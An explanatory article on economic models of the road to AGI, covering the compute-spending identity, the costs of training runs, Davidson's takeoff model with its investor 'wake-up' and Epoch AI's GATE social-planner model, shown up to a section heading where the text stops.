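# Economic models of the road to AGI: investment, growth and the timing of very large training runs

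## What do economic models of the road to AGI measure?

Economic models of the road to AGI are sets of equations that relate spending on artificial intelligence to the capability of the resulting systems and their effect on economic output. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Economists and AI forecasters build the models to estimate when AGI might arrive and how much it would cost to develop.

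Economic models of the road to AGI use computation as their unit of measurement. Computation has a known price, and AI systems have improved in a fairly regular way as developers used more of it. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) notes that these regularities, called scaling laws, guide both research and investment at AI laboratories.

### The identity behind the models

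Developers use chips for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model performs well on its data. A training run is the computation that produces one model. Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both consist of simple arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶.

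Effective compute adjusts raw FLOP counts for improvements in methods, which let developers get more out of each operation. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation, a given number of FLOP provides three times as much effective compute. The measure needs a base year. For example, one FLOP with 2025 methods might be equivalent to ten with 2020 methods.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the size of the largest run as a product:

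effective compute in the largest run = algorithm quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

This is true by definition, so nobody can dispute it. The disputes start when a modeller says how each factor will move. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of growth rates:

g(effective compute) = g(algorithm quality) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, are a convenient unit for measuring growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter gives a best guess that algorithm quality improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

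| Factor | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Algorithm quality | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Effective compute | about 52× (10× to 260×) | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.4) |

The first two rows multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. Effective compute grows ten-thousandfold in about 2.3 years at the central rate and in nearly four years at the low end of the software range. Rising budgets supply about a third of total growth in the central case, but more than half if algorithms improve only twofold a year.

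That figure is the weakest of the three. The best-known older estimate, by Ho and colleagues using data from 2012 to 2023, was about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for a narrower quantity, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that a model has already reached.

A deeper problem is that the factors may not be separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 by removing key innovations from small models one at a time. Even counting other innovations from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They argue that much of the rest appears only in large runs. In one of their comparisons, reported by Epoch AI, the Transformer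 (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at the frontier, some of the gain that the table credits to better algorithms is a by-product of bigger budgets and would fade if budgets stopped growing. The experiments were far smaller than a modern run, so they are a reason to use the identity with caution rather than a basis for correcting it.

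### Four sums of money

The dollars in the identity are the smallest of four sums that are easy to confuse.

The amortised cost of a run is the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assume that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve, at 0.14 OOMs a year, so a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. At that rate, $1 billion of new hardware running for ninety days costs about $80 million before electricity. They estimate the amortised cost of GPT-4 at $40 million. Amortised cost excludes salaries, and research staff made up 29–49% of the total development cost of the four models that the team examined closely.

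Epoch AI's table of training costs lists Grok 4 at $500 million. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and cost 12.5 times as much, so each dollar bought nearly twice as many FLOP. Estimates of how fast these costs are growing depend on the sample. Cottier and colleagues found that they grew 2.4-fold a year from late 2015 to the end of 2023 for models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) puts the growth at the equivalent of 2.8-fold a year, and the figure in the worked example is higher still.

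The purchase price of a cluster is what the buyer pays up front for the machines. For GPT-4 that was about $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost. In August 2026, Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, held the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the data centre's capital cost at $35.8 billion, which fits the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* of $38 billion up front per gigawatt of capacity. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use them, so the firm that trains a model may not be the one that bought the cluster.

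A laboratory that rents its chips has a yearly compute bill instead. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's to reach about $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. It puts Anthropic's bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Inference cost another $1.8 billion. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 23% and 12% of research compute spending. These estimates cover only three companies. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips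 idle more often. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, but they counted the work behind a single model, whereas Denain and Wu counted all the research compute a company used in a year.

The largest sum is industry capital expenditure (capex), which is what firms spend on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the biggest cloud companies together expected to spend nearly $700 billion for the year, part of it on data centre leases and power contracts that will only provide computation later.

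Confusing the purchase price of a cluster with the amortised cost of a training run can distort a forecast by years. The price of Colossus 2 is seventy times the $500 million cost of Grok 4's training run. A forecaster who mistook that price for the cost of a run would see a jump that should take more than three years at 3.5-fold annual growth. Grok 4's training run used about 10¹⁸ FLOP per amortised dollar, but a forecaster who counts the full purchase price of a cluster must use a FLOP-per-dollar figure ten to a hundred times lower.

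### Output, tasks and research

Modellers connect computation with the economy by starting from a production function, a formula that gives total output from its inputs. Korinek writes the standard version as Y = A F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Labour is the scarce input because people cannot multiply as fast as machines. To represent an economy with AGI and capable robots, he replaces L with L + M, where M is machines that can do anything a worker does. The formula then has no scarce input, so output can grow as fast as people can build machines.

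That describes the end point. On the way there, AI does some tasks and people do the rest, and the result depends on how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists usually express this with a parameter, ρ (rho). Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks, and let yᵢ be the amount of task i that gets done. Then

Y = (average of yᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1 this is an ordinary average, and a surplus of one task fully makes up for a shortage of another. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, output approaches the level of the scarcest task. Models of automation mostly use negative values of ρ, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit total output. This is called a bottleneck or Baumol effect.

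Davidson works out how strong the drag is in a simplified economy with no capital. Let AI take over a share x of tasks. The workers move to the remaining tasks, and each of those now gets 1/(1−x) times as much labour as before. If AI merely keeps pace on its own tasks, output rises by that same factor. If AI does its tasks in unlimited quantity and ρ is negative, its terms vanish from the average, and what remains gives

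maximum gain in output = 1 / (1−x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by something between 2 and 8, however many copies of the AI are running. The upper figure would be 4 with ρ = −1 and 32 with ρ = −0.25. Davidson describes the evidence for his choice of ρ as only weakly relevant, so any model that relies on ρ involves a good deal of guesswork.

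The other piece of theory concerns research. In semi-endogenous growth models, technology improves because people work on it, but each further gain takes more effort than the last. A simple form is

g(technology) = r × g(cumulative research)

where r is the number of times technology doubles when the total research ever done doubles. From historical data Davidson estimates r at about 5 for computer hardware and about 1.25 for AI software, the latter on what he calls a shaky estimate of past spending. Take the software value and suppose that researchers have so far put in 100 units of effort. Doubling algorithm quality costs them another 74 units, the next doubling 129, and the one after that 225. If yearly effort stays flat, progress slows. Money therefore enters the identity three times: directly, in the budget for the run, and again through the research that raises the other two factors.

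### From an assumed budget to a modelled one

The first detailed forecast of this kind took the budget as given. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on impact and differs from that of AGI. She used biological analogies to estimate the computation required. According to Epoch AI's summary, her median estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on the computation performed over the whole evolution of nervous systems.

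To estimate what training runs would be affordable, she projected the three factors of the identity separately. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half. Spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. She based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Together these rates add about 0.4 OOMs of effective compute a year, less than a quarter of the current central estimate.

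Cotra's forecast started with a budget of $1 billion in 2025, within a factor of two of what Grok 4 cost that year. Her growth rate has been less accurate. She assumed that budgets would double every two years, or grow 1.4-fold a year, but recent budgets have grown more than twice as fast. According to Davidson, spending in her forecast grew only 3% a year after reaching about $200 billion. At her initial growth rate, spending would take a little over fifteen years to reach that level.

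The more basic limitation is that Cotra's forecast takes the budget as an input, so developers would spend the same amount in a given year whether the previous generation of AI had earned trillions or nothing. Later modellers tried to explain the spending, and they made very different assumptions about funders.

In Davidson's model, investors increase spending at a modest pace until AI can readily automate a certain share of tasks. They then "wake up" to its economic potential, and spending grows faster. He concedes that this rule is makeshift and doesn't account for what any investor stands to gain.

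In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, an imagined social planner, a single decision-maker, chooses all saving and investment to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household. In the basic version, this planner has perfect foresight: it knows in advance what every dollar spent on computation will eventually produce, and it invests accordingly from the first day.

Economists can also work backwards from what firms have already spent to what those firms must believe for the spending to make sense, a method called revealed preference. For example, if a company buys chips that lose 28% of their value in a year, it must expect them to earn at least that much that year, after running costs.

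## What happens to spending once investors see what AI could earn?

In the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson published in 2023, investors recognize AI's economic potential when it could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Research budgets, chip production and the share of the world's chips used in one training run then grow faster, until they reach limits that more spending cannot quickly remove, such as the time needed to build a chip factory.

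The model's main result is a median estimate of about three years for takeoff, the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. Higher spending explains part of that speed, but more of it comes from AI doing a growing share of the research as it improves.

### How the model runs

According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the group coded the model and ran the simulations. A simulation moves forward in short steps of time and repeats the same calculations at each step:

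1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, counted in FLOP with 2020 algorithms.
2. It converts that figure into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess version, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them.
3. It checks whether the world has enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. It nearly always does.
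4. It feeds labour, capital and AI into three production functions, which, as *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains, cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their outputs determine the budget, the chips and the algorithms for the next step.

Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if adapting the workflow to AI would be profitable and an organisation that made it a priority could finish within a year. The milestones therefore describe what AI could do, and actual use may lag far behind.

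### What wakes investors up

Davidson thinks AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions when he wrote. He therefore expects a wake-up before AGI, when governments, large technology firms and armed forces notice this gap. He expects this to happen by the time AI is actually producing that much value, but thinks impressive demonstrations will probably convince them sooner.

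His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, puts the 6% trigger at about $3 trillion a year. World output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to labour, so the trigger is 6% of $50 trillion. AI revenues at the time were somewhere between $10 billion and $100 billion, and he took this to mean that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

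Investors in the model increase their spending once AI reaches a certain capability, which can happen before AI has earned much. The extra money might come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outsiders who have seen a good demonstration. Davidson did not model either source in detail and instead guessed the overall growth rates.

### What grows faster afterwards

His growth rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 22% multiplies a quantity by e^0.22, or about 1.25, in a year. The recent rates below are those available when he wrote. He used the growth of semiconductor revenue for chips.

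| Quantity | Recent growth | After wake-up | Yearly multiple after wake-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | about 4% | about 17% | 1.2 |
| Software research | about 20% | about 25% | 1.3 |
| World spending on chips | 6–18% | about 22% (doubling every 3 years) | 1.25 |
| Fraction of the world's chips in the largest run | about 150% (2012–2018) | 75% or 110%, up to a cap | 2.1 or 3.0 |

The full *Takeoff speeds report* calls these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", which is fair. For chips, Davidson assumed that demand after wake-up would exceed anything the factories could supply. Even in 2022, nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips, because Nvidia, which sold most of them, had data-centre revenue of only about $10 billion. His 22% is therefore a guess about how fast the world can expand chip production. He averaged three comparisons: the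 recent revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the growth of munitions output in the Second World War, and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory.

The model's dollars therefore also represent real quantities of chips and researchers. If a rush to buy chips only doubled their price, the extra spending would not count as growth.

For hardware research, he looked at earlier surges in spending. American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, space research grew 36% a year from a small base, and Nvidia's research budget grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. In the model, faster spending growth speeds up progress only slowly, because progress depends on all the research ever done. If yearly spending has long grown at 5%, the accumulated total equals about twenty years of current spending, and a year or two of faster growth hardly changes it. After eight years of 17% spending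 growth, the total is still growing at only about 10% a year. FLOP per dollar therefore keeps doubling every three years or so at first. If the accumulated total ever grew at the full 17%, FLOP per dollar would double about every nine months.

Growth in spending on software research changes least, since it was already 20% a year. When it rises to 25%, algorithm quality doubles every 2.2 years. Davidson's data on image recognition implied 2.5 doublings of algorithm quality for each doubling of cumulative research, but he halved the figure, following Cotra, who had argued that researchers would be slower to cut the cost of something nobody had done before. Keeping the original figure would bring AGI forward by about three years.

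The biggest change is in the fraction of the world's chips that a single run uses. In mid-2022 the largest publicly known run had used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *Takeoff speeds report* roughly estimates that the world's stand-alone graphics chips could perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, and that one run could realistically use a tenth of that, for example 30% of the chips for four months. That left room for at least a thousandfold increase. Davidson expected rising budgets to reduce this room to 1 to 2 orders of magnitude by 2030. In the model, the fraction then stays constant until wake-up, when it starts to rise again.

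Davidson gives two different speeds for that climb. The summary describes it as a threefold increase each year and also as a growth rate of 72%, which is only a twofold increase. In the full report, he starts from 2012–2018, when the fraction grew tenfold every eighteen months. He expects the engineering to become harder, so he settles on tenfold every two years, which is a rate of about 110%, or threefold a year. But when he adds up the components of growth a page later, he uses 75%, which is about twofold.

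Spending on one run can rise to 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion when the model was written. This cap assumes that at most 10% of world output is spent on chips and at most 10% of the chips are used for one run. Cotra's ceiling was about a quarter as high. In most simulations, AGI arrives before spending on any run reaches the 1% cap.

### The distance to cover

How long the faster growth must last depends on the effective FLOP gap. This is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, and he finds anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible. He says the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% of tasks through a few isolated successes such as driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

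His evidence is varied and points in different directions:

- An upper limit comes from the requirement for AGI itself. He doubted that a run of 10²⁷ effective FLOP would be enough for 20% of tasks. If AGI takes 10³⁶, the gap must be below 9 OOMs.
- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's. He guesses that crossing the gap might take two further improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs.
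- Among humans, a brain that is 10% bigger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. By what he calls heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times bigger would gain about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times bigger might need a hundred times the training compute, so this suggests 2 OOMs.
- Companies find it hard to hand over part of a job to AI without reorganising the rest. If AI can do little useful work until it can do nearly all of it, the gap is smaller.
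- Some tasks may require training in which the model works for months, rather than seconds, on each example. In that case the gap exceeds 5 OOMs.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of the draft objects to how Davidson combined these. The reviewer argues that the comparisons with brains give only lower bounds, because they put ability on a single scale and ignore how uneven AI's abilities are across tasks. When lower bounds disagree, the highest is the one that matters, but Davidson came closer to averaging them. This objection seems right, and it suggests a gap wider than 4 OOMs and a slower takeoff. The reviewer still sees a good chance that takeoff will be much faster than the model predicts. A new trick comparable to chain-of-thought prompting, in which an AI writes out its reasoning before it answers, might close the gap within a few years, and a model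 of smooth progress cannot represent such a jump.

### From eight years to three

Davidson begins with a toy calculation that leaves out any help from AI. Dividing a continuously compounded rate by 2.3 converts it into OOMs per year. Just after wake-up, the growth of effective compute in the largest run is then

0.10 (world spending on chips) + 0.33 (fraction of chips) + 0.10 (FLOP per dollar) + 0.13 (algorithms) = 0.66

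which he rounds to 0.7. Once the fraction reaches its cap, its term disappears and growth falls to what he puts at about 0.4. Suppose the gap is 4 OOMs and the fraction has room to grow by 1. The other factors have to supply the remaining 3 OOMs at about 0.4 a year, and that takes about eight years.

The result barely depends on whether the fraction doubles or triples each year. If it tripled, it would reach its cap after two years instead of three, but it would still contribute only 1 OOM, and the other factors would still need about eight years to supply the rest. The fraction's growth rate matters only for very small gaps. A gap of 1 OOM would take about 1.2 years to close if the fraction tripled each year and 1.5 years if it doubled.

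The inputs matter more, and they are now dated. A 2025 re-estimate of the model uses Epoch AI figures in which effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, or 1.1 OOMs. At that rate, 4 OOMs would take a little under four years without any automation, so the re-estimate gives a much earlier date for AGI. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of algorithmic progress would shorten that time further.

The full model adds frictions to the toy version. New chip designs reach production only after a delay, each year's output is only part of the world's stock of chips, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress. With these frictions and no automation, takeoff lasts about twelve years.

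Automation cuts the twelve years to five. A simplified formula from the *Takeoff speeds report* shows how:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI on research, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has taken over. With f = 0 only people matter, and with f = 1 only compute does. For a given f, research input grows at the rate

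(1−f) × g(L) + f × g(C)

After wake-up, human software research grows at 25%, while the world's effective compute grows at about 76% (22% from spending on chips, 23% from FLOP per dollar and 31% from algorithms). The two terms are equal when f is about 0.25, which matches Davidson's finding that automation outweighs rising human investment in research once AI does roughly a quarter of the tasks. For spending on chips, the crossover comes at about 45%, because machines and buildings play a larger part in producing goods. So the investors' wake-up matters most early on, before AI's own contribution overtakes it.

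The simulation uses a stricter formula, in which a negative ρ creates bottlenecks and only physical capital can do some tasks. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. That is why the feedback in the model runs mostly through research.

To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with parameters drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. The median takeoff was about three years, two years shorter than in the best-guess run. One reason is that Davidson discarded any draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortened takeoff to about four years. The remaining one-year difference comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than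 the rest of the economy.

| Percentile | Takeoff in the simulations (years) | Takeoff in Davidson's own view (years) | Full automation possible in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2029 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2032 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 2043 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 2070 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 2100 or later |

The simulations' takeoff figures include only runs in which AGI arrives before 2100. Davidson's own distribution is wider at both ends. He gives more weight to a sudden jump in capability, which could carry AI across even a large gap in under a year, and to slow deployment and other delays that the model leaves out.

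The median date of 2043 is ten years earlier than the 2053 he gets from Cotra's biological anchors with the same assumptions about how much compute AGI requires. The gap is really somewhat larger, because automating all cognitive work is more demanding than her "transformative" AI. A slightly different version of the model, presented in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the model's website, gives 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years.

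Investor wake-up explains little of the difference between Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. In the best-guess case, where AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, her framework gives 2050 and his gives 2044. He estimates that the work of AI systems short of AGI brings the date forward by about six years and faster growth in spending on the largest run by only about two, while other features of his model push it back. Developers can also often get better answers from a given model by letting it compute for longer, so a smaller training run might be enough for full automation. When he includes this trade-off, the best-guess date is about five years earlier.

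### Why an easier AGI means a faster transition

In the model, the difficulty of AGI affects both its date and the length of takeoff. If AGI requires only 3 OOMs more effective compute than the largest run so far, the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks cannot be wider than 3 OOMs. An easy AGI also comes early, while the largest run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips, so a developer can close much of the gap by using a larger fraction. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a large buyer that buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and does a training run 100 times bigger than any before it. That purchase alone could close a gap of 2 OOMs or less.

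Lowering the median requirement for AGI from about 10³⁶ FLOP to 10³¹ brings the median date forward from 2043 to 2033 and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

Oddly, this implies that bigger training runs now would make a later takeoff slower, because they would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending. Davidson does not take this as a reason to recommend them, because they might also show investors what AI could earn and bring AGI forward by many years.

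He also reaches the seemingly paradoxical conclusion that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. A wider gap lowers the 20% threshold, so useful AI arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research. This holds in the model when only the gap changes, but in reality whatever widens the gap may change other things too. If AI is hard to fit into existing work, for instance, the tasks left to humans may also hold up research more. Widening the gap to 7 OOMs, lowering ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25 and removing the option of longer computation gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

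### How much depends on the trigger

The user of the model chooses the effective compute required for AGI and the size of the gap, and the code places all the other thresholds, including the 6% one, at fixed proportions of the gap. With the best-guess values, AI can perform the first tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP, the 6% threshold is at about 5 × 10³⁰, and the 20% threshold is at 10³².

Suppose a forecaster comes to believe that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than she had thought, but learns nothing new about the easier ones. She raises the requirement for AGI to 10³⁹ and widens the gap to 7 OOMs, which leaves the 20% threshold where it was. But the spacing below 20% widens in proportion to the spacing above it, so the 6% threshold drops to about 5 × 10²⁹. Investors then wake up roughly two and a half years earlier, even though her view of the tasks that trigger the wake-up hasn't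 changed.

The link has some justification, since easy tasks may be widely spread if difficult ones are. But this is a substantive claim about the economy, and few people who move the slider will know they are making it. Tying the lower thresholds to the 20% level instead doesn't change the wake-up date, but takeoff in this example then lasts eleven years, compared with 8.6 in the original code. The model's headline figures should therefore have a margin of error of at least a couple of years for this choice alone.

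Even if 6% is a guess, a trigger of 3% or 10% would move wake-up by about a year. In the same example, effective compute takes about two and a half years to grow by an OOM before wake-up. The lower trigger would reduce the threshold by about a third of an OOM, and the higher one would raise it by a little under half an OOM. The length of takeoff would change even less, because takeoff is measured from 20%, after investors have woken up with any of these triggers. Davidson's list of the seven parameters that matter most for takeoff speed includes neither the trigger nor the growth of human investment. The requirement for AGI and the effective FLOP gap are at the top of that list.

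Another criticism is that wake-up happens all at once. Every investor in the world changes course on the same day, in both chips and research, whereas real funders differ in what they believe and how fast they can act. If the change began at the 6% mark and took four years to complete, the largest run would fall about 0.6 OOMs behind the model's path, or roughly one year's growth. If it began well before the mark, the early and late parts would roughly cancel out. Davidson worries that the model may instead be too gradual, because the growth rate of hardware research spending changes at wake-up but its level does not jump. A one-off doubling of budgets would make chips improve sooner. Spending may also already be growing faster than his model projects for the period just after wake-up. Training costs now grow about 3.5-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold in his calculations, although the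 2.6-fold figure excludes price increases.

The model has had little testing against the past. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the following ten years, but notes that Davidson had probably chosen some parameters to fit that period. The reviewer also wanted the model to explicitly include delays between developing an AI system and using it. Davidson accepts that leaving them out makes AI affect the economy too early in the model, but he expects short delays in AI research and chip production, where AI companies do not have to win over customers or satisfy many regulators.

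Davidson concedes that his model leaves out profit, the omission that bears most directly on spending. Investors in the model never consider whether they will get their money back. Competition might force AI companies to pass nearly all the value they create on to their customers, in which case they could struggle to raise more than a few billion dollars for a run, however impressive the technology. Investors with more foresight might instead start spending heavily long before AI can do 6% of tasks. The model also can't produce a slump, because the share of tasks that AI can do never falls, so investors never lose interest.

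He defends leaving out expected profits by arguing that supply will set the pace. If buyers want more chips than factories can make, exactly how much they would have been willing to pay hardly matters. This is reasonable for years when demand is that strong, but whether it will be depends on expected profits. Epoch AI's GATE calculates the amount invested within the model.

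## How much would a planner who foresees AGI invest?

A planner who knew that AI would eventually do all human work would have invested about $25 trillion in it in 2025, or 24% of world output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports this result from Epoch AI's GATE model, run with its default settings. The five largest cloud companies actually spent roughly $380 billion on capital that year, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*.

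GATE's social planner foresees AGI from the start, so the model has no wake-up moment. The planner divides world output between consumption and investment, and spends on AI the amount that best serves future consumption. The model has three modules: one turns money into compute, one turns compute into automated tasks, and one turns automated tasks into output, part of which is reinvested in compute. Full automation in GATE requires more than AGI because it includes physical work.

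### From money to compute

Three quantities determine how much computing the planner has. The stock of chips, Q, counts the FLOP they can perform in a year. Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of FLOP a year that one dollar of chips provides, and it starts at 10¹⁸. Software efficiency, S, is algorithm quality relative to 2025. Effective compute, C, is Q × S, and in one year it changes by

change in C = g(S) × C − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

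where I is the value of the year's new chips at list price, and the 0.3 means that 30% of the stock wears out each year. Better algorithms improve every chip already installed, while a better chip design improves only new purchases. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, praises this distinction and knows of no earlier model that makes it.

The planner can also pay for research, where R is yearly spending:

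g(H) = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × R_H^λ

g(S) = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × R_S^λ

Epoch AI chose the constants θ so that hardware efficiency initially grows 27.5% a year and software efficiency 70%. The default λ is 0.14, so ten times as much research spending speeds up progress by only 38%. The φ terms capture how ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves. *GATE* uses default φ values of 0.0769 for hardware and 0.32 for software, so each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by about 5% for hardware and 20% for software.

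Progress in the model also slows as it approaches a ceiling, which for algorithms is 10,000 times the 2025 level. After a hundredfold gain, with research spending unchanged, software efficiency would grow only about 8% a year. Epoch AI calls the ceiling highly speculative, and newer estimates of algorithmic progress fit it poorly. At the central estimate Epoch AI gave in February 2026, tenfold a year, algorithms would reach the ceiling in four years. Even the low end of its range, twofold a year, is faster than the model's starting rate of 70% a year.

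The planner cannot simply buy as many chips as it likes at the list price, because factories and their suppliers take time to expand. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost, an extra charge that rises with the speed of expansion. If x is the year's new chips divided by the existing stock, then with default settings

cost per chip ÷ list price = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

The 2 is a timescale in years, which Epoch AI based on the 1.6 to 2.2 years it usually takes to go from building a chip factory to producing chips. The exponent of 4 is Epoch AI's judgement. In GATE, costs for ordinary capital rise with the square of investment, and Epoch AI assumed that the chip supply chain is much harder to expand.

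| New chips in a year ÷ existing stock | Cost per chip ÷ list price |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (replaces worn-out chips) | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.3 (doubles the stock) | 16 |

### From compute to output

The planner divides effective compute between training and inference. If D is the amount that goes to training, the size of the largest run, C_T, grows by

change in C_T = D

GATE treats all training as one run that never ends. Epoch AI defends this because training compute grows so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total. But it also means that nobody in the model trains a rival system. In a podcast with his fellow economist Andrey Fradkin, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), Seth Benzell says he would divide the training figures by five, because five leading laboratories duplicate each other's work, though he accepts that this might delay things by only a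 year.

The share of tasks that AI can do, f, stays at 10% until training passes a threshold and then rises with the logarithm of compute:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C* − log threshold) / (log T − log threshold)

Here T is the requirement for full automation, by default 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. Users can set it from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a range that Epoch AI took from Cotra's biological anchors. C* is the size of the largest run, increased by up to 2.5 OOMs because a model that computes for longer can handle harder tasks. The default threshold is about 10³⁰·⁶, and each OOM beyond it automates another 15% of tasks.

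Under these settings, new automation starts very soon. Allowing for the 2.5 OOMs, it begins when the largest run reaches about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2025 algorithms, about 230 times its size at the start of the simulation. If effective compute grows 52-fold a year, the current central estimate, that takes less than a year and a half. Full automation is much further off. Even with the 2.5 OOMs, the largest run has to grow by a factor of about 10⁸, and better algorithms can supply at most 4 OOMs of that. More and better chips have to supply the other 4, which is one reason the planner spends so heavily on them.

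AI that can do a task still needs chips to run on. GATE measures AI labour in "digital workers", the inference compute devoted to a task divided by the compute needed to match one person at it. The easiest task takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a year per digital worker and the hardest takes 10²⁴. At 2025 list prices, a digital worker for the hardest task needs $1 million of chips, and one for a task in the middle of the range needs about $30. AI labour on easy tasks is therefore practically unlimited from the start, and the work that AI cannot yet do limits output.

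The production function combines human and digital workers across tasks with ρ = −0.65, a value that Epoch AI took from the middle of published estimates. This total labour input then combines with ordinary capital, K:

output = A × labour^0.65 × K^0.35

GATE holds the level of technology, A, constant, so AI raises output only by adding labour, not through inventions that make the rest of the economy more productive.

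### What the planner maximises

The planner chooses the path of consumption per person, c, that maximises

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

where t is time in years, n is population growth (0.25% a year) and β is impatience (5% a year). The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, someone whose consumption has doubled gets 63% less benefit from a further dollar than before. Each year consumption and all forms of investment must add up to no more than world output. A computer program solves the problem by starting from a guess at the whole path and improving it step by step over a horizon of about 160 years.

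The planner does not have to start from what the world was spending in 2024. In Davidson's terms, investors "wake up" on the first day of the simulation.

### Why the spending comes before the revenue

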